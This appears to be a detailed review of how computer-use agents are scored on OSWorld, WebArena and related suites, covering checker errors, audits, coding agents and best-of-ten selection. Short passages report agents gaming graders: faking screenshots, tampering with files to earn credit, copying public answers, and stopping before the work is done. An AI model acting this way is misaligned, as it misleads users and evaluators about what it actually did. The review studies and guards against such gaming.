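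Across these pairs, the estimated effect of the update ranges from zero to about eight points, depending on the agent. To separate the repairs from differences in prompts, machines and luck, someone would have to score the same recorded runs with both the old and the new checkers. Even that would miss runs that failed because a website blocked the agent or the harness set up the computer badly.

### The errors that remained

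Epoch AI reviewed the repaired suite when the best score was almost 70%. One reviewer examined every task and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, still had serious errors, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks.

Some reference answers were wrong. One task is to find the median price in a table, and the reference answer is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. Another is to find hire cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but its checker also requires noon on both dates, which the instruction never mentions. A third refers to the "IMDB Top 30 list", and the reviewers couldn't work out which list that was. They also found checkers that were too lax.

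If every faulty task rejected correct work, an agent that did every task correctly would score about 90%. But checkers that accept incorrect work raise scores, so the net effect on any particular agent is uncertain.

Many more instructions were ambiguous but not clearly wrong. One tells the agent to align a text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed on whether this instruction was fair. They found that working out the intended meaning was often the hardest part of a task. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at guessing what instructions mean, without getting better at operating software.

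About 10% of the tasks also depend on live data from the internet, so they can become harder or impossible at any time. In one, the agent has to use TripAdvisor to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. The checker looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass. The maintainers have labeled the tasks that are likely to change in this way.

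### Whether to repair a test in place

XLANG Lab presented OSWorld-Verified as an upgrade of the existing suite and kept it in the same place online. It repaired checkers rather than replacing tasks, partly to keep scores continuous. The lab also wanted everyone to use the same version, because developers who found a problem had usually fixed it only in their own copies.

Epoch AI objects to changing a fixed benchmark after its release. When the maintainers correct a task that was impossible or needlessly hard, scores can rise even if the models haven't improved. Epoch says the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and checkers, while the maintainers say they changed instructions only when they had to. Small clarifications may account for much of this difference. After the July release, the maintainers changed about another 10% of the instructions before Epoch's review.

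Leaving the errors in place would have kept old and new scores comparable, but correct work would have continued to fail. The July update at least has its own name, and the maintainers tested many agents again. Epoch's objection is stronger for the later changes, because two scores labeled "OSWorld-Verified" can come from tests with slightly different instructions. These later changes affect about 36 tasks, which make up about ten points of the total score, although most of the changes probably didn't alter the result.

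### An audit of failed runs

The repaired checkers still reject some correct work. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five suites had marked as failures. The OSWorld runs came from three agents on OSWorld-Verified, so they were graded after the repairs.

Two AI models independently reviewed each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed. The reviewers looked for two kinds of wrong verdict: runs the checker rejected although the agent had done the task, and runs where the task was impossible on the computer or website provided.

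| Suite | Failed runs examined | Correct work rejected | Task broken | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

One OSWorld task requires showing the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery. Most of the other errors came from checkers that failed valid solutions they weren't written to accept. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum but failed because the checker didn't accept the form of the answer. All five broken AssistantBench tasks had problems on the live web, such as one search engine returning an error and another then showing a CAPTCHA.

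The figures for individual suites are rough. The margin of error spans 10.4% to 22.0% for all 150 runs, about 10% to 29% for OSWorld, and about 10% to 42% for WebArena. The reviewers also disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that all four judged, the share they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one AI model to 20.2% for one human group. These runs included the hardest cases, so the reviewers probably agreed more on ordinary runs.

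A wrong verdict on 17.5% of failures doesn't mean that scores are 17.5 points too low. Checkers rejected correct work in 14% of the failed OSWorld runs, and the effect on the score depends on how often the agent failed:

missing points = (100 − success rate) × share of failures in which the work was correct

For an agent with a success rate of 45%, this gives 55 × 0.14, or about 8 points. For an agent at 80%, the same share would give about 3 points. But the share may well be larger for stronger agents. As an agent improves, it stops failing tasks that were only difficult, so tasks with faulty checkers make up more of its remaining failures.

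Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't say how many successes were recorded wrongly. Epoch AI found such errors where checkers were lax, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's checkers overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. An agent's true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than its published score, depending on whether its runs include more wrongly recorded failures or more wrongly recorded successes.

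The audit also examined why agents failed in the 122 runs that were correctly marked as failures. Only nine of these failures began with a misplaced click or choosing the wrong control. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of failed OSWorld runs. They counted every run that contained such a click, while Dong and colleagues recorded only the earliest decisive error and included four web suites. Still, the difference fits other evidence that grounding had become a smaller obstacle.

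### Repairs to WebArena

WebArena's self-hosted sites don't change on their own, but its checkers had similar faults. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), the source of Dong and colleagues' web runs, had already shown that rule-based checkers tend to understate web agents' success.

In *WebArena Verified*, published later in 2025, El hattami and colleagues audited all 812 tasks. They kept the websites, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. The new checkers compare values by type instead of searching the answer for a piece of text or asking a language model to judge it. ServiceNow, the business-software company that maintains the repaired suite, gives an example in its documentation, *WebArena-Verified*. The task is to count a shop's successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. An agent can mix "Jan", "Feb" and "March" in its answer because the checker converts them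 to full month names before it compares the numbers.

The agent must also state whether it was retrieving information, changing something or opening a page, and whether it succeeded. For tasks that change a website, the checker verifies that the change reached the site's stored data. These rules make the suite more flexible but also stricter, because some of the original checks passed agents that had completed only part of a task.

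For the one agent that El Hattami and colleagues report on, the repairs reduced the number of wrongly failed runs by about 11%. Any rise in its success rate would be smaller than 11 percentage points, because wrongly failed runs are only a fraction of all runs and the stricter checks may have removed some successes. The published result doesn't show whether a typical agent's score went up or down.

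Later work on the original checkers shows that they can distort comparisons as well as individual scores. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* compares GPT-5.5 with limits of 15 and 25 steps on the same 165 tasks. According to the automatic checkers, it completed 49 tasks with the 15-step limit and 43 with the 25-step limit. People then reviewed the failures and found correct work that the checkers had rejected, which raised the totals to 58 and 57 and removed almost all of the difference.

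ServiceNow's version also deals with Epoch AI's objection to silent changes. Every result includes the suite's version, the task's revision number, and checksums (short codes that change whenever a file does) for both the tasks and the checkers, so researchers can tell whether two scores come from the same test. The harness saves the network traffic between the browser and the website, which lets researchers rescore an old run with new checkers without repeating it.

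Even with these safeguards, some scores remain ambiguous. The hard subset of WebArena-Verified has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract and 258 in the documentation, so a score on "the hard subset" needs a version number too. Self-hosted suites can also lose tasks when their files become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) tested its agents on 789 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia needed for the other 23 couldn't be downloaded.

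## Late 2025: agents that write code instead of clicking

In August 2025 an agent called CoAct-1 took the lead on OSWorld-Verified with 60.8%, partly by writing scripts for work that earlier agents had done with the mouse. OSWorld's checkers test only the final state, so a spreadsheet with the right values passes whether the agent filled it in by clicking or by running code. A script also avoids the misplaced clicks that had caused many earlier runs to fail, and it can do in one step what might otherwise take most of the steps an agent is allowed.

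### One spreadsheet task done both ways

One OSWorld task that Epoch AI describes is to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the contents of the cell above. The range has 120 cells, and the spreadsheet is already open in LibreOffice Calc when the agent starts.

An agent that works through the interface can fill a gap by dragging from the filled cell above it down over the blanks and pressing Ctrl+D, which copies the top cell into the rest of the selection. It repeats these two actions for every gap in the four columns, so 20 gaps take 40 actions. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, the agent gets through all 40 without a mistake only about 67% of the time. An experienced user could select all the blanks at once through the search window and enter a single formula, but an agent can do this only if it knows the method.

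An agent that writes code first has to find out which file is open. It can then run a short Python script that uses openpyxl, a free package for editing spreadsheets:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("table.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for column in "BCDE":
    for row in range(2, 31):
        cell = sheet[f"{column}{row}"]
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet[f"{column}{row - 1}"].value
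book.save("table.xlsx")
```

The script starts at row 2 because row 1 has nothing above it. It works downwards, so when several blanks follow each other, each filled cell supplies the value for the next. The script is the same length however many gaps there are.

Scripts can still go wrong. If the cell above contains a formula, Ctrl+D adjusts the references for the new row, while this script copies the formula unchanged. The open Calc window also keeps showing the old version until someone reloads the file, and saving from that window could overwrite the script's changes.

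### CoAct-1

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three agents. The orchestrator, which runs on OpenAI's o3, reads the task and a screenshot, makes a plan and assigns subtasks one at a time to either of the other two agents, without operating the computer itself. The programmer uses the smaller o4-mini model to write Python or terminal scripts, and the screen operator uses the version of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent offered to developers.

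The programmer runs a script, reads the output and can revise its code for up to 20 rounds. The screen operator gets up to 25 mouse or keyboard actions per subtask. Each then sends a summary back to the orchestrator and starts the next subtask with an empty memory. The orchestrator's prompt requires it to try the programmer first for file operations such as editing a spreadsheet. Afterwards, it should have the screen operator reopen the file so it can check the result in a screenshot.

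CoAct-1 reached 60.8% with 150 steps and 59.9% with 100. The closest competitor without a coding tool, Agent S2.5 with o3, scored 56.0% with 100 steps, completing about 14 fewer tasks than CoAct-1 did with the same number of steps. CoAct-1's advantage appeared only in longer runs. With 15 steps, it scored 39.8%, less than the 42.4% of o3 with Jedi-7B, which only operated the screen.

To find out what the code contributed, Song and colleagues also ran the system with only one of its two working agents.

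| Task group | Programmer only | Screen operator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Daily (browser, email, video) | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Professional | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |
| Average steps | 1.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

Adding the programmer to the screen operator raised the total score by 10 points, or about 36 tasks. The largest gain, 21 points, came in office work. The full system scored 70.2% on spreadsheet tasks, equivalent to 33 of 47, while GPT-4o with the grounding model OS-Atlas had completed two in 2024. The full system also scored 78.3% in the code editor VS Code.

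Adding the programmer did not help with operating-system tasks: the full system completed one fewer than the version without it. This is probably because a screen operator can open a terminal window and type commands itself.

The orchestrator may have contributed more than the code. The screen operator's model scored 31.4% when it worked alone with 100 steps, but 50.7% inside CoAct-1 without the programmer. That version apparently kept the o3 orchestrator, so better planning and checking could account for much of the 19-point difference. Replacing o3 with o4-mini as the orchestrator also lowered the full system's score from 60.8% to 43.4%. Giving the programmer the stronger o3 instead of o4-mini did not raise the score, which was 58.7%.

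CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps on the tasks it passed, compared with 15.22 for GTA1. Writing code can't explain the whole difference, because CoAct-1 averaged 11.2 steps even without its programmer. The averages also cover different tasks. OpenAI's agent averaged only 6.14 steps, but it passed about half as many tasks as CoAct-1, probably including fewer of the long ones.

On Windows Agent Arena, CoAct-1 scored 52.5%, compared with 29.8% for Agent S2, an earlier agent. It completed 83.3% of the tasks in Windows settings and the file manager but only 30.4% of the office tasks, so an agent that can write code may still do poorly with documents.

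Some of its failures came from not knowing which setting to change. In one task, it had to stop the cursor from jumping from VS Code's debug console back to the editor. The programmer searched the settings for words such as "debug" and "console" and missed the right setting, whose name refers to a break in the program. In another task, it hid a type of folder only for the current project, but the checker looked for a change to the user's general settings. The code worked as intended, but the programmer had misread the scope of an ambiguous request.

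### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI classified all 361 OSWorld tasks by hand. It estimated that an agent could complete about 15% of them (about 54) with only a terminal, and that in another 30% (about 108) scripts could replace much of the intended work on the screen. It based these estimates on how often its two reviewers agreed.

Some of the terminal tasks explicitly require a terminal. In one, the user asks how to force a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer to quit "from the command line". In others, the agent can choose the method. It can install a VS Code extension from a file, for example, through the menus or by typing `code --install-extension` followed by the file's location. The larger group includes many spreadsheet tasks like the one above, in which the agent may need to look at the screen only to find the file.

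These shares describe what scripts could do, which may differ from what agents did. CoAct-1's programmer completed 35.7% of the tasks without the screen operator, somewhat below Epoch's combined 45%. More recently, *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a command-line agent that never saw the screen was about as accurate on OSWorld as an agent with the same model that used screenshots, and needed about half as many steps.

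Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research got a similar result in *Hybrid Computer Use*. They let GPT-5.4 combine code, the accessibility tree and ordinary screen control. It scored 65.6% on OSWorld with all three and 66.1% after they removed screenshots and mouse control. An agent can therefore get close to the human figure without screenshots. The result doesn't show that code alone can solve two thirds of the suite, because the agent could still press buttons through the accessibility tree.

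Even agents without a coding tool sometimes write code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 use the ordinary interface to install openpyxl and pandas (a package for working with tables) when its task was to collect contact details from several documents in a spreadsheet. Epoch saw other cases but didn't count them. An agent that can open a terminal and type can run scripts, so removing its coding tool makes scripting less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

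### What ready-made tools add

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents gain when they can skip parts of the interface. They gave agents 158 tools, small programs that each do one job, such as creating a sheet or installing an extension. Agents called them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. At every step, an agent could call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. The table shows average success rates over three runs with a limit of 50 steps.

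| Agent | Screen only | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |

Tools helped most when a capable model was bad at operating the screen. They almost doubled o3's score when it worked alone, but added only 2.4 points in Agent S2.5, where a grounding model found the places to click. Tools and grounding models both make up for poor clicking, so their gains overlap. Qwen2.5-VL was also bad at operating the screen, but it gained little because it rarely used the tools successfully.

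The tools may have suited these tasks unusually well. Jia and colleagues made 72 of the candidate tools by having o3 solve OSWorld tasks in code and converting the successful solutions. They took others from existing collections, then removed any that were useful for only one task. By their count, the final set could save effort in 250 of the 361 tasks. Agents still had trouble combining tools. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4 completed none through the screen alone and only 16.7% with the tools.

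Later comparisons show that direct commands are faster than clicking but don't always succeed more often. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same 343 tasks both ways. It completed 73.0% using the screen, averaging 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% using commands and scripts, averaging 141 seconds per task.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version of the command-line approach on 440 tasks in 18 applications. Command-line agents had to use ready-made commands for each application and couldn't write scripts to edit the files directly. The best of them completed 48.2% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best screen agent. The command-line score rose to 69.3% after the researchers used the checkers to identify missing commands and added them. This higher score is an estimate of what complete commands would allow, so comparing it directly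 with the screen agent's score would be misleading.

According to the same study, a graphical interface can help because it supplies defaults, such as the name of a new object, that a command-line agent has to work out for itself. A command-line agent can therefore create the right object under the wrong name and fail the task.

### Coding on the leaderboard

The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard has a "coding action" column that marks systems able to act through code. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard from 7 August 2026 lets readers compare the best scores with and without this label over time. The table leaves out systems that ran each task several times and chose the best attempt, such as Agent S3's highest-scoring versions.

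| By the end of | Best with coding action | Best without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CoAct-1, 60.8% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% | +4.8 |
| October 2025 | GTA1 with GPT-5, 63.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | +0.5 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5, 66.0% | UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 67.1% | −1.1 |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7, 83.6% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | +3.2 |
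| 7 August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | +4.2 |

At these dates, systems with a coding tool usually led, but by less than five points. The gap was sometimes wider between these dates, reaching 7.4 points in February 2026 and 9.5 in late July, before Claude Fable 5 narrowed it a week later. Over the whole year, the best score without a coding tool rose by 30 points. Coding tools can therefore explain only a small part of the rise at the top of the leaderboard, although some models without a coding tool may have typed commands into a terminal.

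The 4.2-point lead in August 2026 amounts to about 15 tasks, and each of the two systems was run once. Their models and scaffolds may also differ in other ways. The rest of a scaffold can affect scores considerably, even when systems use the same model. Among four systems that used Claude Opus 4.5, with one attempt per task and a limit of 100 steps, UiPath's agent scored 67.1% without a coding tool, while three agents with coding tools scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3%.

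The label also covers very different systems. GTA1, which has special actions for files and cells, gets the same label as CoAct-1, which can write any program. The column doesn't record how many tasks a system solved with code.

### How agents divide their work on longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a harder successor to OSWorld from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, classified what models did during its 108 long tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange data without using the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on such work and about 37% on the graphical interface.

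The two approaches led to almost the same partial scores, 49.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the main results. GPT-5.5 did well when the data had a clear structure but missed requirements that appeared only on the screen. Claude was better at keeping track of information held in the interface. XLANG Lab had only one run per model to classify, and the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which approach is better.

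Models given the same tools use them differently. In the Microsoft Research tests, 94% of Claude Opus 5.5's calls to the desktop tools used screenshots or mouse and keyboard input, while 80% of GPT-5.4's calls used the accessibility tree.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that code can help on long tasks, because it compares agents that use the same model. Its main agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, works with files and application data through code. It hands a subtask to a screen-operating agent only when it finds no other way, which happened in 28 of the 108 tasks. The strict score rose from 20.6% with the standard screenshot agent to 26.9%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80.

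StateAct also has better planning and memory and a separate agent that checks the saved result, so code was not the only improvement. Without this final check, the strict score was 23.1%. With only a terminal, the same model scored 15.7%, below the screenshot agent.

On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct scored 78.4%, barely above the screenshot agent's 77.3%. By 2026 a strong model could already complete most of those tasks through the interface, so writing code could improve the score less than it had in 2025.

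### Does a script count as using a computer?

Yang and colleagues argue that a user who asks for a corrected spreadsheet wants the file, and that a screenshot shows only part of its contents. A cell that displays 1,240 may contain that number or a formula that produces it, and some rows may be hidden. An agent can read the actual contents with code, while finding them through the interface may require clicking on each cell and scrolling.

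Wang and colleagues argue that making agents imitate people by using screenshots and a mouse holds capable models back. On this view, a benchmark that banned scripts would measure performance under an artificial handicap. Many people who work with computers write scripts, and Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a test of general computer use.

Critics object that a score earned with scripts is weak evidence of whether an agent can operate an interface. Epoch AI warns that a model can improve on OSWorld mainly by getting better at Python and terminal commands. Jia and colleagues call it unfair to compare agents that use tools with agents limited to the screen. The difference matters in practice because some applications can't be controlled through commands, as *ClawGUI* (2026) points out. It adds that users can't easily follow or interrupt work done outside the visible interface.

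Agents with a terminal may also leave the requested work undone. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated user's personal computer, found that they tended to work out an answer in the terminal and stop without carrying out the task in the application. The researchers therefore told OpenAI's agents to use the terminal to look things up and the graphical interface to make changes.

Both sides have a point, because they are asking about different abilities that an OSWorld score on its own doesn't separate. CoAct-1's 60.8% is a fair measure of how often it delivers the right result on these tasks, which is what matters to someone who wants a finished spreadsheet. The 50.7% it scored without its programmer is more informative for someone who needs an agent to operate a program that can only be used through its graphical interface.

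Under either view, an agent should not get credit for cheating. Epoch AI notes that an agent could find OSWorld's public reference files online and copy the answer, although Epoch knows of no case where this has happened. OSWorld 2.0 still grades the final state, but its maintainers searched for ways an agent could earn credit by tampering with files, browser storage or APIs without doing what the user asked.

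*WeaveBench*, by Li and colleagues, instead uses 114 tasks meant to require both the screen and code, such as finding a fault by playing a game and then correcting the game's source code. In tests of several models, no agent passed more than 1.8% of the tasks with the screen alone or 3.5% with the command line alone. With access to both, the best combination of model and software passed 41.2%. The judge also checks how the agent got its result and gives no credit for tricks such as fake screenshots. GPT-5.5 scored 53.5% when only the results counted, but 33.3% with this check.

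## October to December 2025: running a task many times and keeping the best attempt

In mid-2025, XLANG Lab put the best agent, CoAct-1, at 84% of the human score on OSWorld. On 16 December 2025, the San Francisco start-up Simular (2025) announced that its agent, Agent S3, had reached a success rate of 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.36%, and called it the first agent to pass that mark. To get this result, Simular ran Agent S3 ten times per task and had a model choose which attempt to submit.

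The table gives the scores from Yutori's copy of the verified leaderboard. Every run had a limit of 100 steps. The single-run scores are averages over ten runs of the suite for GPT-5 and five for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Date | Models | One run per task | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2025 | GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | – |
| 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, five runs each | – | 72.6% |

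The record therefore combined two companies' models, with half of the ten attempts coming from a different model. The description of Simular's software package, *gui agents*, presents the rise from 66% to 72.6% as a single step, which makes it look as if repeated attempts alone produced it.

### Why Simular wanted more than one run

Simular's introduction to its Agent S3 system describes inconsistency as the main obstacle for computer-use agents. A stray click, slow response or unexpected pop-up can derail a long task, so the same agent may complete it once and fail the next time. Earlier methods that used more computing power on a task had mostly applied it within a single run. GTA1, for example, compared possible actions at each step but followed only one path.

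Simular's tests support this diagnosis. The ten GPT-5 runs had similar totals, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or about five tasks. But on 159 of the 361 tasks, at least one run passed and at least one failed.

Simular also improved the agent's success rate on a single attempt. The previous version, Agent S2, had a manager that divided each task into subgoals and a worker that carried them out. With GPT-5, it scored 48.8%. Removing the manager let the agent change its plan at any step and raised the score to 57.9%. Adding a coding agent raised it to 62.6%. The average time per task fell from 2,367 seconds to 891. With the same model, these scaffold changes added 13.8 points, almost twice the 7.3 points later gained by making ten attempts and keeping the best.

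### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in N runs = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an agent completes a task 40% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 64% in two runs, 87% in four, and about 99% in ten (1 − 0.6^10).

But the agent can submit only one of the ten runs. On average four of them are correct, so a random choice would succeed 40% of the time, exactly as often as a single run. Everything beyond that depends on the selector:

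success rate = chance that at least one run is correct × chance that the selector then picks a correct one

A selector that picks correctly 78% of the time would raise the success rate on this task from 40% to about 78%. Adding more runs would hardly help, because at least one run is already almost certain to succeed.

This calculation is too optimistic for a whole suite of tasks. GPT-5's average success rate in Agent S3 was 62.6%. If every task had that chance of success and the runs were independent, at least one of four runs would succeed on 98% of tasks. In Simular's test, at least one succeeded on only 74.7%.

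One reason is that an average hides large differences between tasks. If an agent always completes one task and never completes another, its average stays at 50% however many times it runs them.

Runs can also fail for the same reason. All ten use the same model, which has the same gaps in its knowledge and tends to interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way each time. If those gaps include where a program keeps a setting, the model may well miss the setting in every run. A website that blocks automated visitors can stop all ten runs, and a faulty checker can reject all ten even if the work is correct.

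### How Agent S3 chooses a run

The harness first starts several copies of the same virtual machine. An agent works on the task in each copy without seeing what the others do.

A run can contain up to 100 screenshots, so ten runs can contain far too many for a model to compare easily. A second model therefore goes through each run and writes down what each action changed on the screen. Simular calls the resulting list a behavior narrative. It keeps only the facts that might matter to the task, such as a new value in a cell or a setting that is now on.

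A judge model then reads the narratives of all the runs together and picks one, citing facts from the narratives to justify its choice. In the December system, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the narratives and GPT-5 made the choice. OSWorld's checker then grades the chosen run. The judge doesn't see the checker's result, so its choice is part of the agent's performance.

Simular compared this with a selector that scored each run separately. Simular adapted WebJudge, the automatic grader for Online-Mind2Web, to rate each run from 1 to 5, then submitted the highest-rated run and broke ties at random. The table shows the results for ten runs by GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-5.

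| How the run was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No selection (average of single runs) | 49.8% |
| Separate score for each run | 50.4% |
| Comparison of short summaries, three to six sentences per run | 55.0% |
| Comparison of screenshots | 56.0% |
| Comparison of captions, one per screenshot | 56.8% |
| Comparison of behavior narratives | 60.2% |

Scoring each run separately was almost useless for choosing the best one. Several runs can look equally plausible, and they then tie on a five-point scale. Comparing the runs side by side may reveal a step that one of them left out, such as applying a second search filter. Separate scoring also got worse as the number of runs grew, and was worse at ten runs than at four, probably because each extra run gives the judge another chance to overrate a failure.

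Comparing runs accounts for at least 4.6 of the 10.4 points gained, and narratives scored 3.4 points higher than the best of the other formats. But the screenshot format was at a disadvantage because Simular could fit only 50 images into the judge's input, or five from each of ten runs.

GPT-5 judged GPT-5 Mini's runs, so some of the improvement came from a stronger model's knowledge. In a test with Qwen3-VL, an open model, a single run per task scored 33.3% on average. The score rose to 40.9% when Qwen wrote the narratives and judged ten runs, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both instead. Less than half of the gain therefore came without GPT-5's help.

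The judge's instructions also suit OSWorld unusually well. They state that an agent must close Chrome's settings tab for changes to take effect, and that it should preserve a spreadsheet's layout and leave no toolbars or pop-ups open. If no run satisfies the request, the judge should prefer one in which the agent declared the task impossible, which helps on OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks. Some of these rules would be sensible anywhere, but others seem to be based on how OSWorld's checkers grade, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

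The method also helped on two other suites. With three runs by GPT-5, it raised Agent S3's success rate on Windows Agent Arena from 50.2% to 56.6%, a gain of about ten tasks. On AndroidWorld, a suite of phone tasks, it raised the rate from 68.1% to 71.6%.

### More runs and mixed models

The first few extra runs brought most of the improvement. The scores for two to five runs in the table below come from a separate test, apparently also with GPT-5.

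| Runs per task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.6% | 64.7% | 66.1% | 68.0% | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The dip at five runs is probably due to chance. In another of Simular's tests, four GPT-5 runs gave 66.5% instead of 68.0%, so differences of one or two points between these figures mean little.

In the same series, Simular tried having the judge compare two runs at a time, with the winner then compared against the next run. For ten runs, this takes nine comparisons, while the multiple-choice version takes one. Pairwise comparison also scored lower at every number of runs from two to five, so Simular chose the multiple-choice version.

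Extra runs help only if each has enough steps to finish the task. Simular tested different ways of dividing a fixed total of steps among runs. When the total was small, a single run did best because the shorter runs all ended too early. With 200 steps split into four runs of 50, choosing the best of them beat a single agent by about four points. With 1,000 steps in total, ten runs were about six points ahead.

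Simular also tested pools of four runs from different models. The last column shows how often at least one of the four was correct, which is the score a perfect selector would get.

| Four runs per task | With the judge's choice | With a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, two each | 64.9% | 74.1% |
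| GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two each | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, two each | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two each | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| One run from each of the four models | 68.4% | 80.5% |

The three strongest models each have an upper limit of 74% to 75%, but any two of them together reach 78% or 79%. They evidently fail on partly different tasks, so adding a second model helps more than running the first one more times. A weak model doesn't bring this benefit. Replacing two of the GPT-5 runs with GPT-5 Mini lowered both the actual score and the upper limit.

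The pool of all four models had the highest upper limit because it contained a correct run most often, but it scored 3.2 points lower than the pool of GPT-5 and Opus. GPT-5 Mini's runs were more likely to be wrong, and the judge had to avoid choosing them.

Simular chose the GPT-5 and Opus pool for its record attempt because that pool had scored highest in this comparison, which also used OSWorld. Choosing the best of 11 pools by their scores on the test tasks favours a pool that was lucky on those tasks, although the effect is probably small. Going from four runs to ten then raised the score from 71.6%, slightly below the human figure, to 72.6%, which is above it.

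### How often the selector is right

For the ten GPT-5 runs, the judge's choice affects the score only on the 159 tasks that some runs passed and others failed. The judge picked a passing run on 78.4% of these, or about 125 tasks. Its total score of 69.9% corresponds to about 252 tasks, so all ten runs passed about 128 other tasks. All ten failed the remaining 74 or so.

From these figures one can work out the upper limit:

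(128 + 159) / 361 = 79.5%

A perfect selector would have scored 79.5%. Picking at random would have matched the single-run average of 62.6%, so the judge gained 7.3 of the 16.9 points available, or 43%. On the 159 tasks alone, a random choice would have been right about 62% of the time.

Simular then inspected the 35 or so choices that the checkers had marked wrong. Its reviewers accepted 23 of them as correct, because some checkers allow only one predefined solution. This raised the judge's accuracy from 78.4% to 92.8% and the score on the whole suite from 69.9% to 76.3%. But the reviewers looked only at failures, so they could raise the score but not lower it by catching any wrong runs that the checkers had passed. The 76.3% also isn't comparable with the human figure, because nobody reviewed the students' failures in the same way.

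The 12 choices that were still wrong had two causes. In eight, the narrative contained a mistake. For example, one task was to make a photo's colours more vibrant, but the agent set the vibrancy to −17.0. The model writing the narrative missed the minus sign and gave the value as 17.0. Letting models zoom in on such details helped little.

In the other four, the screen-operating part of the agent failed to notice that the coding part had already done the work. One task was to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one run, the agent checked the result of its code and stopped. In another, it decided that the code had failed and started over with the mouse. The judge, which read descriptions of the runs, chose the second because its many actions produced a longer and more convincing narrative.

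### Ten attempts against one

Simular's announced lead was 0.24 percentage points, which is less than one task out of 361 and well within the human figure's margin of error. These numbers support, at most, the conclusion that the two scores were about equal.

That comparison also gives the agent ten attempts at each task and the students only one. If ten students had tried each task and an eleventh had chosen the best result, they would very probably have scored well above 72%, because all ten would rarely have made careless mistakes on the same task. With one attempt per task, Agent S3 using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0%, about six points below the students.

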